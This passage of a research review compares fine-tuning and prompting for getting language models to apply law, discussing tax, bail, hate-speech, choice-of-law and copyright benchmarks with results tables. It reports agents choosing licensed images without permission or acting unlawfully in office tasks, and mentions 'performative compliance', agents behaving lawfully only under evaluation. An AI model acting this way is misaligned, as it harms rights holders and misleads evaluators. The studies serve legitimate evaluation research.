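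Fine-tuning also had a disadvantage in this comparison, as the fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT found 55% of the formal paragraphs, while GPT-4 with the definitions found 81%. Out of 1,000 paragraphs, about 120 are formal. GPT-4 would flag about 420 paragraphs, including 97 of the formal ones, and LEGAL-BERT would flag 120, including 66 of the formal ones. LEGAL-BERT is clearly better for measuring historical trends, but a lawyer who must not miss a relevant passage might prefer GPT-4's longer list.

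Gnadt and colleagues' fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model also missed more than half of the punishable tweets. A developer can raise recall by lowering the probability threshold at which a model flags a case, but this produces more false alarms.

### Charges, citations and prison terms

*JuDGE* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chinese criminal judgments, shows that fine-tuning can improve one part of a legal decision and leave another unchanged. Models read the facts of a case and wrote the entire judgment. A program then extracted the charges, the cited articles of the criminal code and the prison term, and compared them with those in the real judgment. The researchers fine-tuned models on 2,004 judgments and tested them on 501 others.

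The table shows the results for the chat version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters. The scores for charges and citations are F1 scores. The prison score is 1 minus the error divided by the longer of the predicted and actual terms, so predicting 12 months when the court imposed 18 gives a score of .67.

| Method | Charges | Citations | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and instruction only | .924 | .624 | .666 |
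| Solved examples in the prompt | .938 | .716 | .673 |
| Fine-tuned | .952 | .774 | .660 |
| Fine-tuned, with similar cases and statutes in the prompt | .961 | .773 | .680 |

The model could already identify most charges, so fine-tuning had little room to improve that. Its citations improved much more, with the share of cited articles it found rising from 50% to 78%. Some of that gain may come from learning which articles Chinese judgments customarily cite rather than which offence fits the facts. The average judgment has 1.26 charges but cites 4.31 articles, since courts also cite general provisions. One fraud judgment, for example, cites the article on fraud together with articles on fines and on surrender and confession. Solved examples in the prompt produced over half of the improvement in the F1 score, which fits this explanation.

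The prison score did not improve. Judges have considerable discretion over prison terms, and 2,004 judgments spread over 142 charges may provide too few examples of each kind of case. Smaller and weaker models did improve on prison terms, but not necessarily because they learned about sentencing. The Chinese legal model LexiLaw went from .04 to .59, and some of that gain may come from producing output that the program can read, since unreadable output scores zero. Su and colleagues found that the legal models often copied the examples in their prompts instead of using the facts of the case. They suspect that earlier legal training had damaged the models' ability to follow instructions.

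Adding ten retrieved articles and two similar cases to the prompt, during both training and testing, hardly changed the Qwen chat model's citation score. The same addition raised the three-billion-parameter base model's score from .667 to .719. The Qwen chat model, the stronger of the two, may have needed the extra text less, or the irrelevant articles among the ten may have cancelled the benefit.

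### Training on cases with and without statutes

The studies so far don't show whether fine-tuning on statutes adds anything to fine-tuning on cases. Srivastava, Raj and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this in *IBPS*. They collected 150,430 bail judgments from five Indian High Courts and fine-tuned Phi-4 to predict whether the court would grant bail and to explain why. One version trained on the details of each case, such as the alleged conduct, the arguments and any criminal record. The other also trained on the text of the applicable statutes. Srivastava and colleagues tested both versions and the original model, each with and without statutes in the prompt.

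| Training | Accuracy, no statutes in prompt | Accuracy, with statutes | F1, no statutes in prompt | F1, with statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | .47 | .33 | .27 | .17 |
| Cases | .65 | .71 | .45 | .48 |
| Cases and statutes | .79 | .73 | .55 | .58 |

The original model did worse with the statutes in its prompt than without them. After training on cases, it did better with them, even though that training included no statutes. It may have had to learn the task from the cases before the statutes could help.

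Without statutes in the prompt, the version trained on them was .14 more accurate than the version trained only on cases. With statutes in the prompt, its lead fell to .02, as we would expect if the prompt can replace exposure to the law in training. But its lead in F1 was .10 whether or not the prompt included statutes, which is evidence against this.

The test was probably too small to resolve this conflict. Three legal experts annotated a special test set of 100 cases. If the results come from that set, each difference in accuracy between two models has a standard error of about .06. The lead of .14 would then be a little over two standard errors, and the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

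The accuracy figures also look better than they are, because Indian courts grant most bail applications. They granted 77% of applications for regular bail and 73% of those for anticipatory bail, which protects someone who expects to be arrested. They refused 61% of prosecution requests to cancel bail. If the test set has equal numbers of all three types with similar outcomes, always choosing the most common result for each type would be right about 70% of the time. The version trained on cases alone did no better, even with statutes in the prompt.

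The version trained on statutes was also trained on much more text. By the published averages, each case came with about 340 tokens of case details and 800 tokens of statutes. Srivastava and colleagues did not train a version on the same amount of unrelated text, so they can't rule out that more training of any kind would have helped. Still, both versions started from the same model and used the same cases, which makes this better evidence that statutes add something to labelled cases than a comparison between a specialised model and a general one. The comparison only covers fine-tuning, though, and Phi-4's pre-training data may well have included these statutes.

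### Adding knowledge or bringing it out

The argument that pre-training must supply the law fails if fine-tuning can add legal knowledge, rather than only bring out what a model has already learned. But a study of the American bar exam shows that better handling of format can easily be mistaken for greater knowledge.

Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025), in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, fine-tuned two small models on practice questions from seven areas of law. They tested many combinations of prompt and answer format on 200 other questions. Averaged over these combinations, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 35.8% to 51.6% after training on ten questions per area. Over the same training, the share of malformed answers fell from 30.5% to 1.6%. If all the malformed answers counted as wrong, the accuracy on the remaining ones was

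$$\frac{0.358}{1-0.305} \approx 51.5\% \;\text{ before, and }\; \frac{0.516}{1-0.016} \approx 52.4\% \;\text{ after}$$

So almost the whole gain came from writing answers in a form the program could read. Seventy questions were also unlikely to teach a model American law. The best single combination rose from 62% to 67% with 20 questions per area, then fell back to 62% with up to 225.

Fine-tuning can also teach a general skill, such as finding text by its citation, that helps a model use the law it is given. *BLT* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested whether models could find the text at a given citation, or the citation for a given text. Some of the statutes were made up of invented words, so no model could have learned them in pre-training. GPT-3.5 often failed, for example by returning the wrong subsection. After fine-tuning on 9,900 such exercises, it scored between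 98% and 100% on each type.

The researchers then gave it questions that require applying the US tax code, with the relevant sections in the prompt. The training exercises had involved finding text, not working out taxes, but the fine-tuned model got 168 of 276 questions right, compared with 150 before fine-tuning. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would get about 138 right. The improvement could be due to chance, but a real improvement is plausible because a model has to find the right subsection before it can apply it.

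The results on defamation and Supreme Court reasoning are harder to explain by format or reading skill alone. Phi-4 and the 128B model had reasonable scores before training, and GPT-4 almost always returned one of the requested labels. In a two-dimensional plot of the 128B model's internal states before training, Steigerwald and colleagues found that the rare classes lay close together. They infer that the model could not tell these classes apart and that fine-tuning had to create the distinction. But such a plot can hide differences in the thousands of dimensions it leaves out, so the model may have had the information without using it.

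Reversing one boundary in the training labels would directly test whether the model learns it from them. For instance, mockery of people's looks could be labelled harmless and criticism of their work punishable. If the model learned the reversed boundary as quickly as the real one, it must have learned the real one from the labels. If it needed far more examples, it was probably relying on what it already knew about insults when it learned the real one.

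### How many labels, and who makes them

Learning the answer format takes the fewest labelled examples. In the bar exam study, fine-tuning on a single question per area cut Llama 3's malformed answers from 30% to 12.5%. Learning how often an outcome occurs doesn't take many either. With 300 randomly chosen, labelled tweets, a developer could estimate the share of punishable ones to within about four percentage points. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that a few dozen to a few hundred labelled examples were usually enough for a fine-tuned model to beat the commercial models.

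Learning a legal boundary can require many more labelled cases. In the charge prediction tests by Shui and colleagues, BERT was far more accurate with about 100,000 cases than with 1,120. The number needed also depends on how rare the case type is. A kind of insult that makes up one tweet in 1,000 would appear only about three times in the GermEval defamation data, and labelling more cases of common types won't help a model recognise it.

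Developers can have a model write the missing examples. Steigerwald and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 2,634 tweets for the rare classes, showing it the definitions and five real examples each time. They did not measure whether these tweets helped. The tweets may have taught the models little about the legal boundary, because the instructions required each one to be a clear example of its class. A model needs correctly labelled borderline cases to learn that boundary, and those are the cases another model is most likely to mislabel.

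Machine-made labels are less risky when the answer is already in the text. Srivastava and colleagues used Phi-4 to extract the facts and outcome from each bail judgment, and recognising that a court granted bail is much easier than predicting it. However, the extracted facts come from a document the court wrote to explain its decision. A judge who refuses bail may describe the applicant's criminal record in more detail, which would make the outcome easier to predict than before the hearing.

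Extra examples of a rare class can also make a model predict that class too often. When Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on prosecution decisions and raised one rare class's share to 55%, the model started to give that label far too often. In the defamation data, the generated tweets raised the punishable share from 13% to 25%, but results were still good on tweets in their natural proportions.

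### When the law or the country changes

A fine-tuned model learns to judge cases as courts or annotators did at the time. When parliament changes the law, the old labels can become wrong, and judgments under the new law take years to accumulate. India replaced its Penal Code and Code of Criminal Procedure in July 2024, so the section numbers throughout the bail study's training data now refer to repealed law. The judgments in *JuDGE* span 20 years, and some may apply versions of the Chinese code that are no longer in force.

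Putting the new text in the prompt helps only if the model follows it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested this by making a small change to a section of the US Code, such as raising a number by one, and asking models to repeat the provision. In 1,000 trials, GPT-4-turbo returned the old wording 44 times and Claude 2.1 did so 17 times. Both models are outdated, and repeating a provision is easier than applying it. GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on amended provisions returned the amended text in all 100 of its tests, so developers may be able to train models to rely on the supplied law as well as on past cases.

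Using a fine-tuned model in another country raises the same problem, because its training labels reflect one legal system. Steigerwald and colleagues warn that their models and class boundaries need fresh testing before use on another platform, in another language or under another legal system. On the violence task, where the rarest class had only 27 real examples, scores fell below estimates even on new tweets from the same contest. The version that did best on the training data had an estimated macro-F1 of 66.3 but scored 51.1 on the hidden tweets. An earlier version with a lower estimate of 57.2 scored 54.8.

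A platform that operates in 20 countries would therefore need labelled cases from each country, including doubtful cases, and would have to replace some whenever the law changed. Putting the current statute in the model's prompt costs much less, but it only works if the model can apply the statute.

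## When instructions do work: rule-like norms, step-by-step questions and agents told to comply

Models apply some norms very well when the law is in the prompt. In one 2026 experiment, GPT-5 decided a legal dispute 200 times and followed the supplied law every time, while federal judges given the same papers followed it 52% of the time. The best results come from norms whose text or precedents leave little open, so the statutes and cases in a model's pre-training may still matter for other norms. Agents that must obey the law while doing a job can also break rules that they can state correctly.

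### A dispute over which state's law applies

Klerman and Spamann wrote the dispute for an experiment with 61 US federal judges. A passenger suffers severe injuries in a car her friend is driving, and a court has put her damages for pain, scarring and similar losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her collect all of it, while Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

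Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota's standard has the court choose the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann intended to mean the state where both people lived. The accident never happens in that state, so the two doctrines always give opposite answers. The researchers also varied which party was more likeable, for example by making someone a paramedic or a drug dealer.

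In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same papers: an earlier judge's findings, a memorandum from each side, and the full text of the cases and statutes the memoranda cited. They ran each of the eight versions 25 times and repeated the experiment with seven other models.

| Who decided | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
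| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 always followed the South Dakota standard and never followed the Wyoming rule. It chose the state where both people lived every time, and Posner and Saran suggest that it treats this as the right answer whatever the doctrine. Most American states have moved away from the Wyoming rule, so exposure to the more common approach in training may have led GPT-4.1 to apply it even when the prompt required the Wyoming rule.

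GPT-5 followed the papers even where they were out of date. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann had run their experiment. When Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the papers and asked whether Kansas has a cap, it answered yes each time.

The 200 perfect runs are narrower evidence than their number suggests. They contain only four legally distinct questions, because sympathy doesn't change the correct answer. The South Dakota standard also left less room for judgment than its wording implies. The case materials quoted a comment that a shared home state is likely to have the most significant relationship where damages are concerned, and they included two decisions in which the state's supreme court applied the law of the parties' shared home. Posner and Saran doubt that even these materials allow only one answer. Some of the judges who "departed from the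 law" may simply have used the discretion that the standard gave them.

The South Dakota result is still encouraging about what a prompt can do. The models could easily apply an open-textured phrase once the prompt contained decisions that had applied it, so they did not need to recall those decisions from training. But both doctrines were surely in their training data, since every American law student learns them, so the experiment can't show what a model without that exposure would do.

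### Tax law with the statute in the prompt

The SARA benchmark has many more questions, all on tax law. It consists of nine sections of the US tax code, edited to be self-contained and unambiguous, and 376 invented cases (*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, 2025). In 276 of the cases, the model must say whether a statement about the case is true, and in the other 100 it must work out the tax. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) notes that GPT-3, an early model, made clear reasoning errors in 2023, especially on invented statutes.

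In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models with all the statutes in the prompt. They also changed figures in the statutes, such as rates and thresholds, and recalculated the correct tax. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | True or false | Exact tax | Exact tax under changed statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 81% | 75% |
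| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 82% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 70% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 80% | 77% |
| o1 | 93% | 72% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 73% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 42% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84% | 8% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 10% | 20% |

The newer models had probably seen the benchmark in training. When they had to pick the original wording of a SARA question from among paraphrases, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% after correction for chance, and GPT-4o about 25%. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that this contamination substantially inflates the published scores.

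The changed statutes are a better test of how much memorisation matters, because no model can have memorised the tax due under rates invented for the experiment. Across all twelve models, the average share of exact answers fell only from 58% to 56%. Kordjamshidi and colleagues call the declines on the tax sums sharp, which fits Claude Opus 4 (49% to 30%) but not most of the others. Changing the figures in both the statutes and the cases brought the average down to 50%.

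Scores fell further on true-or-false questions that involve sums. With changed statutes, most of the reasoning models dropped from 95–99% to about 85%. Many models of different ability ended up with almost the same score, which is odd and may mean that some answers in the key are wrong. The researchers generated the key by running a program version of the changed statutes, so any mismatch between the program and the text would count against a model that had read the text correctly.

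GPT-5 computed the exact tax in 77% of cases, using figures that could not have been in its training data. Among the experiments with real statutes, this result comes closest to refuting the strong version of the thesis. But it does not refute that version, because only the figures were new. The exemptions, deductions and filing statuses came from the real tax code, which is discussed many times in every large model's training data.

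A prompt that appears to contain the statute may also lack the part that matters. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found a SARA question in LegalBench whose statutory text breaks off just before the tax rates. It concerns Alice, a head of household with a taxable income of $97,407. The full section sets a tax of $17,544 plus 31% of income above $76,400, so she owes

$$17{,}544 + 0.31 \times (97{,}407 - 76{,}400) \approx \$24{,}056$$

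A model can confirm that amount only if it remembers the rates. The question was meant to test whether a model can apply a rule it is given, but it instead tests whether the model saw the rates in training.

Strong models fail some questions even when they have the complete text of the rules. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) selected hard questions on tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law, and supplied the rules each time. On 35 hard tax sums, the best result was 44%, with a 95% interval from about 29% to 60%. Since the researchers chose these questions for their difficulty, the scores are a poor guide to typical performance. The researchers also examined cases in which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt to write the problem as a program. For the tax sums, the most common mistake was getting a fact wrong, such as a person's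 filing status. In housing law, more than 90% of the failures came from applying the wrong provision. Length doesn't explain this, because the statutes for the hard housing questions averaged only 588 tokens.

Dou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on programs that solved cases correctly. Its scores improved on most of the other tasks, but it never got more than 10% of the hard tax calculations right. It had at most 65 other tax calculations to learn from, so more examples might have helped.

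The models that did well on tax and choice of law are mostly stronger than those that failed on hate speech. Ludwig and colleagues tested models from 2024 on section 130, and Korre and colleagues used Qwen2 and Llama 3. None of these models was trained to reason at length before answering. Gnadt and colleagues used newer models but switched off their reasoning. Better models explain only some of the contrast, because GPT-4o and o1 were given both kinds of test.

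### Letting a program combine the answers

With the tax code in its prompt, o1 answered 93% of the true-or-false questions correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Von Cossel gave the same model the full text of section 130, definitions of its elements and an instruction to go through them in order. It caught every punishable post, but only 36% of the posts it flagged were punishable. Judging by the published scores, it flagged 78 posts that were punishable and about 140 that were not. Its overall accuracy was 84%, lower than the 91% a program would get by always answering "not punishable".

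In rule mapping, the method that von Cossel tested against such prompts, the model gets one legal element at a time, with a short summary of the law on it, and answers yes or no. A program then combines the answers using "and" and "or" connections that a legal researcher has laid down in advance, so the model never decides whether a post is punishable. For the post that called for Germans to be wiped out, the correct answers are yes for a call for violence, yes for a protected group and no for disturbing the public peace. All three must be yes for the post to be punishable, so the program returns "not punishable".

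The table compares rule mapping with two ordinary prompts on 868 posts. The short prompt contains only the question of whether the post is punishable under section 130(1). The long one contains the same law and steps as rule mapping and an explanation in words of how the elements fit together, but the model reaches the verdict itself. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Model | Short prompt | Long prompt | Rule mapping |
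|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | .35 / .89 | .49 / .69 | .86 / .89 |
| GPT-4o | .37 / .91 | .34 / .99 | .83 / .84 |
| o1 | .34 / 1.00 | .36 / 1.00 | .80 / .82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | .28 / 1.00 | .37 / .93 | .48 / .91 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .34 / .95 | .37 / .94 | .75 / .50 |
| GPT-5 mini | .33 / .97 | .29 / 1.00 | .73 / .14 |

The long prompt did little better than the short one, as Ludwig and colleagues had also found. Rule mapping raised precision for every model. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was higher than the long prompt's for five of the six models, and much higher for the top three. The weights and the legal content were the same in both set-ups, so the long prompt's failure can't be due to missing law or a lack of exposure in training. The models went wrong when they had to put the parts together. Von Cossel observed, for example, that most of the ordinary prompts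 led models to flag posts about Holocaust denial, which is an offence under a different subsection.

Simple probability explains much of the gain, as well as the failures. Suppose a model wrongly marks each of three required elements as present 40% of the time, with independent errors. It then flags only $0.4^3$, or 6%, of harmless posts. But the same multiplication also reduces the share of punishable posts it catches. A model that recognises each element 95% of the time catches 86% of them, and one that recognises each element 52% of the time catches 14%, which is GPT-5 mini's score. Ludwig and colleagues joined several questions about conduct with "or" and had no separate question about public peace. Their scheme therefore had more ways to produce a false alarm, which may be why decision steps hurt in their tests and helped here.

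The size of the gain is less certain than it appears in the table. The dataset's creators used their own fixed formula to derive each label from answers about individual elements, so the labels suit a method that works the same way. Two laypeople supplied those answers, and the 868 posts include only those on which they agreed. On 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, precision for the top three models was between .53 and .62, still about twice that with the long prompt, but only nine of these posts were punishable. Von Cossel is also affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, which has an interest in the method.

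Results from tax law independently support this. In *Imprompt* (2026), splitting SARA questions into programmed steps gave the best accuracy for all three models tested. Kordjamshidi and colleagues had the model only translate the facts of a case into logical statements, and a human-written program then applied the statute. With this method, GPT-4o's share of exactly correct tax amounts rose from 10% to 82%. The model could evidently translate the facts but could not carry out the calculation. On true-or-false questions, the same method lowered the scores of all twelve models by 1 to 12 points. A program helps when combining the parts is the hard step, but it lowers scores when the translation loses something the model could have used.

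### Telling an agent to obey the law

So far the model has judged someone else's conduct. An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, also has to keep its own conduct lawful. A test of legal knowledge would not show whether it does, because an agent might explain copyright law correctly and then put an unlicensed photograph on a client's website without checking the licence.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 600 ordinary office requests, expanded from 60 by rewording, in areas such as data protection, competition and consumer protection. Each request is legal, but an agent can carry it out lawfully or unlawfully. A program checks the values that the agent passes to its tools against a list based on EU legislation. The seven models tested acted lawfully in 38% (Qwen3 14B) to 55% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of runs.

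The researchers then expanded the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, to include the relevant EU articles and an instruction to comply. They tested this only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it made a negligible difference. This is weak evidence against relying on instructions. The interval around Gemini's original score ran from 46% to 65%, so an improvement of several points could have gone unnoticed. The scoring also ignores runs in which the agent did not use the necessary tool, so it would have excluded any success where the legislation led the agent to hold back from an unlawful action.

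A much simpler instruction worked in another test. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) had agents choose an image for a website, a piece of merchandise or a pitch deck. Half of the 200 images were in the public domain and half came from a commercial photo library. The researchers matched the two sets for content and quality, so an agent could tell them apart only by reading the copyright notice in a file's metadata. A suitable free image was always available.

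Each task came with one of four prompts. The neutral one did not mention copyright, and another reminded the agent to respect it. The other two told the agent to hurry, and one of them also said not to worry about licences. The table shows how often the agents and human participants chose a restricted image, averaged over the three tasks.

| Who chose | Neutral | Reminder | Hurry | Hurry, ignore licences |
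|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 10% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 43% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 17% | 47% | 37% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45% | 19% | 48% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

An agent that picked images at random would choose a restricted one about half the time, so the neutral results suggest that many agents rarely checked. Hui and colleagues read the records of 100 violations and found that in about 45 the agent had never opened the metadata. In about 25 others, the agent had opened it but used the image anyway, sometimes because it assumed that the user had already licensed everything in the project folder. A company might subscribe to a photo library, so some of the violations are open to dispute.

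The reminder cut violations by half to three quarters, although it contained no statute, definition or example. The models had already learned enough about copyright to comply, but they needed a cue to check whether it applied. More legal text in pre-training would not obviously have provided that cue.

When the user dismissed licensing, all seven proprietary models chose fewer restricted images than with the neutral prompt, perhaps because any mention of licences prompts them to check. All four open-weight models chose more, and so did people. Ignoring the licences should produce a rate of about 50%, so people's 48% is what one would expect if they had stopped checking, but Llama 4 Scout's 66% is harder to explain.

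People responded best to the reminder. Their lead over the weaker models is clear, but their lead over Gemini 3 Pro is less certain because the sample was small. The 176 participants were divided among twelve combinations of task and prompt, or about 15 people for each. Their 2% violation rate therefore comes from a single violation among roughly 44 people. If their true rate were 10%, like Gemini 3 Pro's, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing at most one violation.

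An instruction may have worked for copyright and not for EU law partly because the agents choosing images could look up the decisive fact. Lichkovski and colleagues scored only an agent's first response, so their agents had to recognise the legal problem from the request alone, without time to investigate. Neither study included a follow-up question about whether the agents' actions had been lawful, which would have separated agents that did not know they were breaking the law from those that knew and did it anyway.

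### Putting the law in both places

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose using both training and instructions. For training, they suggest adding statutes and judgments to pre-training data or repeating those already there, and writing legal rules into the documents that guide later training. They also suggest system prompts that name the applicable areas of law or jurisdictions, and filters that block unlawful requests and actions.

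Only the company that made a leading proprietary model can change its pre-training data. A system prompt is easier to change and can be updated on the day a new law takes effect. Kolt and colleagues note that pre-training data already contains extensive collections of law, and they leave the question of which measures hold up best to future tests. An obvious test would put the copyright reminder in the system prompt and have the user dismiss it. Hui and colleagues tested the reminder and the dismissal only separately.

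Agents that score well on such a test might have learned to behave lawfully under evaluation and act differently later. Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns of this "performative compliance" in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, which examines a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to build agents that refuse illegal acts even when their users would benefit. Performative compliance would be a problem for both legal training and legal instructions.

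### Which norms a prompt can settle

Whether instructions suffice seems to depend less on whether a norm is a rule or a standard than on whether the material in the prompt, including any decided cases, settles the answer for the facts at hand. GPT-5 applied South Dakota's standard without error, while GPT-4.1 never followed Wyoming's one-line rule. The complete tax code settles the answer for Alice, but the version without the rates does not. In the South Dakota task, the papers came close to settling it. The definition of incitement to hatred does not settle the answer, because the reader still has to judge what goes beyond "mere rejection".

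Before relying on a prompt, a developer could check this by giving the same text to two careful readers who don't know the field and comparing their answers on sample cases. If the readers agree, a strong model will probably do well too, as long as a program handles any long calculation. It is better to add decided cases than more definitions where the readers disagree. This is a conjecture, but it fits the finding that laypeople given only the text of section 130 had low agreement with experts.

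The failures on section 130 also leave open whether a prompt could settle what counts as incitement. Ludwig and colleagues gave models from 2024 short solved examples, and von Cossel supplied summaries of the law. Neither gave a model full judgments to compare with the post, the way Posner and Saran did for South Dakota. A comparable test would be to give a current reasoning model the Federal Court of Justice's decisions on the song lyrics and the chant at the march, along with a few dozen others, and check whether it agrees with lawyers about which posts are incitement.
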